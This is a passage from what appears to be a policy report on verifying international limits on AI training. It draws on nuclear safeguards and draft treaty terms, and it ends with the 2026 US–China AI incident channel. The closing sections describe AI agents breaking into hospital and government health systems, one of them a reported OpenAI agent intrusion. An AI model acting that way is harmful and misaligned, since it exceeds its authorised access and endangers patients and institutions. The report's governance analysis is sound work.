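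New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor in place. Satellites can still count silos and submarines, but they can't see how many warheads a missile carries. When relations broke down, the United States and Russia lost the information that depended on cooperation and kept what they could collect alone. An AI agreement that relied entirely on visits to data centres would have the same weakness.

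### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. Those other members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. The checks focus on plutonium and enriched uranium because they are the hardest part of a bomb to obtain.

Each state declares what it has and where. Inspectors then count containers, weigh some of them, take samples and compare the buildings with the declared floor plans. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched the material.

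Inspectors can easily count fuel rods, but for powders and liquids they have to compare the measured amount with the amount the records imply. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If it measures 545 kg, the missing 5 kg may be a theft or a measurement error, so inspectors compare the gap with the expected error. If the standard error is 3 kg, a gap of 5 kg is not unusual, but a gap of 15 kg would need an explanation.

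Inspecting AI would involve both counting items and estimating amounts. Chips have serial numbers, so inspectors could count them like fuel rods. The computing those chips do is more like nuclear material in powder form, because inspectors would have to estimate the total and compare it with the declared work.

The safeguards have worked best at declared sites. Baker reports no known attempt to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under the treaty's full safeguards. But he cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty, and the most advanced programmes usually relied on secret facilities. Iraq ran part of its programme in buildings next to those that inspectors visited, and it came close to a bomb before its defeat in 1991.

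The negotiators had left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret sites, and partly because states would not let inspectors go wherever they wanted. After Iraq, the agency offered states an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces and test the samples for traces of uranium. This is how they found unexplained particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, but the agency still depends heavily on tips from governments to know where to look.

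Baker knows of no major failure under the Additional Protocol, but few states have tested it by cheating. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Inspectors can establish with confidence that a known site complies long before they can establish that the whole country does.

China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for AI, have never accepted such checks on their weapons programmes. Both are recognised nuclear powers, and the agency draws conclusions only about selected facilities in such countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Each would be the other's main suspect under an AI agreement, so the treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for them than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

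### A "significant quantity" of compute

The International Atomic Energy Agency can't investigate every missing gram of nuclear material, so it sets a "significant quantity", its estimate of how much a state would need for one bomb. It also sets a detection time, which determines how often inspectors check.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months in spent fuel |
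| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

For the most sensitive material, inspectors aim for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. Critics say a skilled state could make a bomb with an eighth to a half of the official quantity.

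Under IAEA safeguards, the time inspectors take to detect missing nuclear material should roughly match the time a state would need to turn it into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes this rule, which assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested everything else. An AI inspectorate could likewise cautiously assume that a state has the code, data and building ready and lacks only the chips.

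The counterpart of 8 kg of plutonium has to combine the number of chips with the time they run, because even a few chips will reach any training limit if they run for long enough. An H100 running at half its peak speed would need about 23,000 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a significant quantity under that limit would be 23,000 H100-days. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would be 23 million H100-days.

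A thousand diverted chips could break the lower limit in 23 days, so monthly inspections would be too slow. Inspectors would need seals or cameras that raised an alarm within days. Under the higher limit, even 100,000 diverted chips would take about eight months to break it, so the agency's three-month interval would leave time to respond.

A significant quantity for AI would depend on the starting point. The IAEA inspects plutonium more often than natural uranium because plutonium is closer to a bomb. Similarly, a state with a trained model is closer to a dangerous model than a state with only chips. If a state could make an existing model dangerous with another 10²³ FLOP, it would need only 2,300 H100-days.

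The comparison weakens as training methods improve. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, but an AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its equivalent figure, and many of the facts it needed would be company secrets.

### Chemical plants and germ laboratories

Chemical weapons resemble AI more than nuclear weapons do, in that thousands of ordinary factories handle chemicals that could be used to make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore had to let inspectors into private industry. Its members declare their weapons stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from a treaty organisation in The Hague check the declarations.

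The convention protects secrets through "managed access". A company can cover equipment, switch off computer screens and limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a listed chemical. Inspectors may choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If the host keeps them out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013, gave an incomplete declaration and went on using chemical weapons. Managed access, which lets inspected sites protect confidential information, made inspection tolerable for industry. Yet in the treaty's first 25 years no member used its strongest power, the right to demand a challenge inspection.

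The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 set no quantities to count and created no body to carry out inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, much of it within an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992, after defectors had described the programme to Western governments.

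Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger defence and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use the same equipment, and a few cells are enough to grow a new stock, so counting existing material would be weak evidence of compliance.

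Model weights have the same property, since anyone with one copy can make more. The biological convention suggests that if an AI agreement bans certain models but has no way to inspect, a government that fears its rival is cheating may cheat too, and nobody outside will know for years.

### Which of the agency's tools would work for AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It considers how complex each equivalent would be, whether states would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start, and describes three in detail.

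The agency's Open Source Information System searches news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and an analyst confirms or discards it. An AI version could record new models, chip shipments and patents. Krawec rates it as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which states tell the agency more than they have to. AI companies already publish some test results, and they could add incidents or outside audits. The third tool is a physical inventory listing, an itemised record of all the nuclear material at a site. The AI version would list every chip, server and cooling system in a data centre and would be shared privately with an inspectorate. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international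 body has the power to demand it.

Her ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how well it would detect cheating. A state with a secret project would keep it out of the newspapers and not volunteer a report. The inventory is the hardest tool to introduce, but it would give inspectors precise claims they could try to disprove. The easier tools are still useful alongside it, because the agency finds lies by comparing what a state says with what inspectors and outsiders see. Syria, for example, said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers listed a different purpose.

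### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Baker concludes, with reservations, that states could verify limits on large-scale AI training. He argues that governments have already overcome problems similar to the main objections. For example, states that worry about revealing their data centres have already disclosed their nuclear plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. He roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. The International Atomic Energy Agency's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

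His argument depends on preparing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that governments can strengthen later. He wrote it mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. The argument also has a logical gap, because states that overcame each difficulty in one treaty or another might not accept all of them in a single agreement.

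The comparison is strongest for chips. Like enriched uranium, they are expensive physical objects that are hard to make, and a frontier project needs a great many of them. Their supply chain is even more concentrated than uranium's. Nuclear inspectors have also long worked in commercial power plants, so private ownership is not a new problem. Japan and other industrial countries worried about espionage, but the agency said in 1998 that it knew of no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970.

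The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker for AI models than for the chips used to train them. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect traces of uranium, but a deleted model may leave none. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Experts cannot yet determine with the same confidence, from any measurement of a model, whether it is dangerous.

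Civilian use is also a much larger obstacle to limiting AI than it was to limiting nuclear weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to restrain a weapon without losing the civilian uses of the same technology. Nuclear power involves a few hundred sites, while companies are putting AI into almost every industry. Private firms run many reactors, but governments ran the bomb programmes and could decide to stop them. In AI, the companies that sell to the public also build the most dangerous models, so a limit on those models directly threatens their business.

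Governments also had clearer evidence of the danger when they accepted nuclear inspections than they have now about AI. They had seen Hiroshima, and a Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty recalled that serious talks began only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Even then, inspection grew slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency started with research reactors, extended its checks to all declared nuclear sites, and began looking systematically for secret ones only after Iraq's hidden weapons programme was discovered.

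States may not have decades to strengthen AI inspections. Baker found that the nuclear safeguards agency could adopt new equipment by majority vote, while wider access for inspectors needed each state's ratification, took years longer and still does not apply everywhere. An AI treaty could let its inspectorate change more of the rules by vote, but negotiators of the nuclear safeguards considered similar flexibility and worried that states would use it to weaken inspections.

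## Enforcement, states that stay out, and limits that wear away

The risk of discovery deters cheating only if the other side responds to the violations it discovers. In the earlier example, counting chips, searching for sites and learning from insiders together gave a 78 per cent chance of discovery. If the injured state acts on only half of what it discovers, because it doubts the evidence or fears the consequences, the chance of being caught and punished falls to 39 per cent. In the game between two rivals, a 39 per cent chance still deters cheating when racing alone is worth 5, but not when it is worth 9.

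### From suspicion to a finding

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets out what should happen after a suspected violation:

1. The suspicious state notifies the other, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the suspicious state can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. With credible information, it can ask for one immediately.
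3. If the council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.
4. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include military force.

A state that asks for an explanation first may wait six days for access, even if the council decides at once. 10,000 hidden H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than half that time. A thousand would need 23 days, which leaves time to stop them.

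Delay does lasting damage because a trained model is much easier to hide than the chips that trained it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. He also points out that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Inspectors who arrive late might seize 10,000 chips, but the state could still have a dangerous model and run it on a few other chips.

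The council's voting rule is a bigger weakness than its deadlines. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of every council member, and the first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, and presumably a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. The draft's procedure would work better against a country without a seat on the council.

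The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. These rules protect against harassment and spying, but they also help a state that is cheating. The United States and China would still have inspectors at each other's declared data centres, and each would gather its own intelligence, so the veto matters most for hidden sites.

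Evidence about a hidden site will rarely be conclusive. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival has a secret project. Satellite images then show unusual cooling equipment, which they would show in 80 per cent of cases if there were a project and 10 per cent if there were not. The chance of a project rises to about 30 per cent, so it is still more likely that there is none. A second independent clue of the same strength would raise the chance to 77 per cent, and a third to 96 per cent.

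The government could use the steps of the procedure to gather those clues, but its rival could use the same days to hide the evidence. The clues may also be less independent than they look, for example if two informants heard the same rumour. A refusal to admit inspectors can also mislead, as it did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

The most contested part of the draft lets any member disrupt a violator's AI programme. The member should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. If these fail, or in an emergency, it may sabotage the programme with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. It does not need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action afterwards.

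The draft requires credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, and any attack must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow the target's government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

These conditions are looser than they appear. The draft treats any unauthorised training beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which would include a company secretly using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half as much as DeepSeek-R1 took. Proportionality might rule out an air strike on that company, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it did. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could probably also veto any later finding that the strike was disproportionate.

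The legal basis is weak as well. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first even when an attack is imminent. Members could consent to some enforcement by joining, but the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The draft also allows attacks on countries that never joined and so never consented. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision.

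Escalation is a more serious objection than legality. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iranian centrifuges, reportedly by the United States and Israel, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do, so a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas, or an American strike on one near Beijing, could start a nuclear war. A promise made years earlier not to treat such a strike as a provocation would do little to calm the government under attack.

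Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against weapons programmes, so it is better for a treaty to say when force is acceptable and when it must stop. Clear threats may also make attacks unnecessary by convincing a potential cheat that it would lose its data centres. Barnett adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement. That is plausible for sanctions or a strike on a weak state, but a leader can fear superintelligence and still decide that nuclear war is the greater danger, especially if the evidence leaves a 23 per cent chance that the accused state is innocent.

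### Leaving the agreement

Any member could withdraw from the draft agreement with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or permanently disable every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

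A state that left because it wanted more powerful AI would have little reason to destroy its chips first. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. A departing United States or China would be much harder to coerce, and with 100,000 H100s either could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in about six hours.

Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make withdrawal harder, though their draft does not require them:

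- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's large chip clusters.
- Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence.
- States could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

Any of these could punish a departing state without a bombing raid. Expiring licences would be especially useful, since other countries could enforce the agreement by not renewing them. But they would also give rivals control over chips that hospitals, banks and armies might depend on. A government could switch off the chips during a dispute over trade or Taiwan, or a hacker might do it. Both sides would need to be very confident in the locks before relying on them.

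### Persuading other countries to join

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not last long if a third country kept developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next-closest competitor might catch up in a couple of years. They propose offering such countries access to AI and protection, and putting pressure on those that refuse.

Access to chips is the main inducement to join. Members could buy AI chips from each other with a presumption of approval, while sellers would normally refuse non-members. Non-members would also need authorisation to buy other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including smartphone processors, so a country that stayed out could lose much more than its AI industry.

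A country that stays out could still rent computing in member countries, where inspectors would check that customers were not training forbidden models. The coalition could withdraw that access too, or block the country from using AI models online. It would have to choose how much to withhold, because generous access makes staying out comfortable, while a complete ban gives the country a stronger reason to build its own chips.

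Some governments will care more about their security than about access to chips. A country that fears a neighbour may want AI weapons unless a stronger state promises to defend it, much as American protection has helped persuade Japan and South Korea not to build nuclear bombs. Scher and colleagues list "security" as a benefit of joining but don't describe a guarantee. Such a guarantee would be expensive, and the United States and China might each hesitate to let the other promise to defend a country in its own region.

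Sanctions have worked best when combined with incentives. The UN lifted most of its nuclear sanctions on Iran after the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Sanctions alone did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Middle powers might also bargain together for better terms.

### Why the chip supply chain matters

The threat to withhold chips works only if a country that refuses to join can't buy them elsewhere, as it could if ten countries made them. If the coalition controlled the advanced factories and the companies that equip them, it could cut that country off. The country's existing stock would then gradually wear out, because AI chips usually last only a few years.

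This works slowly, so it would not stop a country that already had 10,000 chips from using them. It would also work better on other countries than on the agreement's founders, because China has its own growing chip industry and American companies design most of the world's AI chips.

The draft is stricter about factory equipment than about chips. Any transfer of the equipment, even between members, needs the council's unanimous consent, because a country could join, build factories, and then leave with the ability to supply itself for many years. The council could also cap the world's annual chip production so that nobody builds up a large reserve.

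Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, but China claims the island and would object to its signing an AI agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

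### How better algorithms weaken a limit

Even if every country joined and complied, a fixed training threshold would restrict less each year, because researchers keep improving algorithms and training data so that the same capability takes fewer FLOP. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will match the capability of today's run of 10²⁶ after log 100 ÷ log *g* years. That is 4.2 years if the requirement falls threefold each year, and 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold.

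Scher and colleagues took the threefold figure from a 2024 study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a 2024 study, for a range of twofold to sixfold. Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, and about ninefold for models with the most efficient algorithms of their time.

The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It traces how the smallest amount of computing used to reach each of several capability levels fell between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average of the trends is 60 times per year, but the median is 16. The post's forecast for the following year is 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

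The newest estimate of the rate is from February 2026. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Epoch's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, has entries up to September 2026 but no newer estimate.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Source of the figure | Until 10²⁴ FLOP matches today's 10²⁶ | Until 16 H100s can match it within a year |
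|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 years | 8.6 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

The last column shows how long it would be before the largest group of chips left unmonitored by the draft could match today's 10²⁶ run with a year of training. Inspectors could prevent that only by monitoring smaller groups. If the compute needed for the same result fell threefold each year, they would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider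 morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

This is why the draft also restricts research. Its technical body would test models trained below the limits to see whether they were becoming more capable, then propose lower limits if necessary. That might keep up with gradual improvement, but a breakthrough could suddenly make the limits too high. One study found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

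### Would progress continue under a limit?

These rates all come from a period without government caps on training, and a cap might slow the improvement itself. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. By removing the main innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Including other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

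Much of the remaining gain appeared only in larger training runs. Ho reports that in their experiments the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ones at ever larger scale, which a cap would stop. However, the largest experiment used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the draft's limit, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

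Ho thinks better data explains most of the rest. One way to get it is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computing. Under a cap, developers could still distil existing large models but would have no new, better ones to use as teachers. This suggests a threshold might last longer than past rates imply, though nobody has measured how much longer.

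The past rates are uncertain too. Ho lists published estimates whose margins of error span 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Researchers often don't know how much computing power a company used, and some models do well on benchmarks because developers prepared them for those tests. A treaty therefore can't safely include a fixed schedule for lowering its threshold, and instead needs regular measurements and a way to act on them.

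### *The Closing Window*

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments, including better algorithms, that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett, one of the draft agreement's four authors, also rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without human help |
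| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; a world with more rival powers, or at war |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection; weak enforcement |

Barnett's ratings are judgements, not measurements, but their order makes sense. Chips eventually wear out, and a new government can reverse its predecessor's position on inspections, while a published algorithm or a copied model stays available indefinitely.

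Several of these developments are more dangerous together. Untracked chips matter more if developers can train a model across many small sites, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips they need. Because new models' abilities are so hard to predict, Barnett also thinks that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance. He therefore wants governments to act early, starting with five measures that he says would cost relatively little:

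- find existing AI chips, fit new ones with location checks that can't be turned off, and encourage small customers to rent chips instead of buying them;
- keep the chip supply chain concentrated, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment;
- pay for research into chip monitors that could withstand attacks by a state;
- require companies to report their models' capabilities, incidents and hardware, and protect whistleblowers;
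- have the United States and China exchange information, such as the locations of large data centres and the progress of their AI.

None of these measures would stop AI development. Monitoring research and company reports would help a government enforce other rules even if it never limited training. The first two measures have bigger drawbacks than Barnett suggests. Steering small companies towards rented chips would strengthen the few firms that own large data centres, and countries without chip factories would have to accept that they might never get any.

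### The risk of choosing the wrong rules

Even people who take the danger seriously may want to wait, because early limits could lock in the wrong rules. Governments that had agreed in 2023 to limit only training would have missed the next year's reasoning models, which can do better on hard problems by running for longer. Their inspectors, budgets and treaty organisation would have been devoted to counting training FLOP while part of the progress came from using more computation after training.

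Treaties are hard to change once governments have signed them. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been amended. They see the unanimity rule in their draft treaty as protection against pressure to weaken the treaty, but the same rule could preserve a mistaken limit. The draft's list of approved training techniques could also delay the use of a safer method until the technical body had approved it.

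The argument for waiting is strongest against fixed thresholds and bans on research, and much weaker against developing chip monitors or locating chips, since governments would need that information to write better rules later. Waiting also does harm that can't be undone if a developer trains a dangerous model in the meantime.

Governments could reduce the risk of a lasting mistake by making the limits expire after, say, three years unless all the members renewed them. The draft has no end date, and its review conferences, held every three years, cannot change the limits on their own. An expiry date would stop one country from using its veto to keep a bad rule. But it would also let one country end a good rule by refusing to renew it, and a state planning to race could prepare for the expiry without breaking the agreement.

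## The United States–China dialogue and incident channel

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They had announced nothing like the treaties described so far. Both commitments are confidence-building measures, which help only if officials use them. Neither limits what either country can build, so there is little to gain by cheating and nothing for inspectors to check.

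### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The United States and China recognised in November 2023 that they needed to talk about AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls the results modest. The most significant came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

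The United States and China did not hold a second official meeting on AI for more than two years. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this to the governments staffing the Geneva talks with general diplomats and security officials who had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them. Politics probably mattered at least as much. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety after taking office, and by April 2025 his administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks.

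In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. According to Asia Society, China announced it as a formal result of the summit, but the United States did not publish a matching statement at the time.

### The September agreement

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in trade talks with China, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism during that round of talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

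The agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House published its summary late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. In both, the governments announce a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

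The American text calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it "AI", although the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The next exchange is promised "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

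### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to an account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When they asked what those might be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

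The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. A missile-defence system that fires automatically would break the first rule but perhaps not the second, since shooting down one missile is not obviously a major operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

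No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, so the evidence for it is Bessent's own account. Xi's remark in Shenzhen is consistent with it but much more general, and he had said almost the same thing about AI as a whole at a Shanghai conference in July. Bessent's account is not yet enough to establish a Chinese commitment.

| Summit in 2026 | In both governments' accounts | In one government's account |
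|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No AI outcome at first | A new AI dialogue (China) |
| Washington, September | An AI dialogue, an incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications | A switch to the term "super intelligence" (United States); a memorandum on preventing military accidents (China) |
| Shenzhen, November | The leaders discussed AI safety | Human involvement in military decisions (United States) |

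### The November exchange

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 21 November the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade mechanism. Three days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. By early December, neither government nor the press seems to have reported that officials met on the 27th.

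That silence is weak evidence that the meeting slipped. According to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026), China's commerce ministry publicised farm talks with the United States the day after they ended on 24 November. It had also confirmed the September AI talks within days. But governments sometimes keep technical meetings quiet. The two governments could also say that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen fulfilled the promise, though the later date in UDN's report suggests that officials were planning a separate meeting. UDN also says the two sides had agreed only to meet again before the end of the year, in which case a December meeting would not be late.

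Other contacts continued, including a two-day meeting on military crisis communications in Washington in early November and talks in Shanghai later that month on avoiding unsafe encounters (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Progress on the accident-prevention memorandum was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

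Trade relations worsened again at the end of November, when the United States warned its companies about new Chinese regulations and China accused the United States of double standards. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an agent built by an American company breaks into the computers of a Chinese hospital. A useful warning would have to pass through several steps:

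1. The company reports the incident to the US government.
2. American officials decide whether it is serious enough to pass on.
3. A named official contacts a named counterpart in China.
4. The message gives the time of the intrusion, the systems affected, whether the agent is still active and what the company is doing to stop it.
5. The Chinese side confirms receipt, warns the hospital and reports what it finds.
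6. Both sides exchange a fuller account once they understand the cause.

The governments have not said how their own channel will handle these steps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without that requirement, officials know only what companies choose to tell them, and a company whose product has broken into a hospital's computer systems may delay reporting it until it has consulted lawyers.

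The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for issuing warnings. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that copied patient records without disrupting anything would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. A low threshold would bring earlier warnings, but more of them would be trivial. If the threshold were high, officials could still be debating the damage while the agent was active.

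One way around this is to have two levels. Technical staff could exchange routine notices about minor intrusions and pass urgent notices to more senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

The contacts need enough technical knowledge to understand a report and enough authority to act on it. Triolo suggests dedicated staff in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could develop into a fuller crisis system as the dialogue matures.

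Triolo believes that whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. The sender can leave out the model's weights and training methods. It may also want to withhold the software flaw that the agent exploited, because the rival's hackers could use a description to break into organisations that haven't yet fixed it. But the recipient needs the times of the intrusion and the internet addresses the agent used to search its own records. Replying is also risky because it may reveal how closely the recipient monitors its networks.

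### The Australian portal and the causes of delay

An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government portal, which VOA describes as a breach of a health data system, shows why a communication line between governments is not enough. Australia is a close American ally whose officials can already reach Washington quickly, so any delay in telling Canberra was not caused by the lack of such a line.

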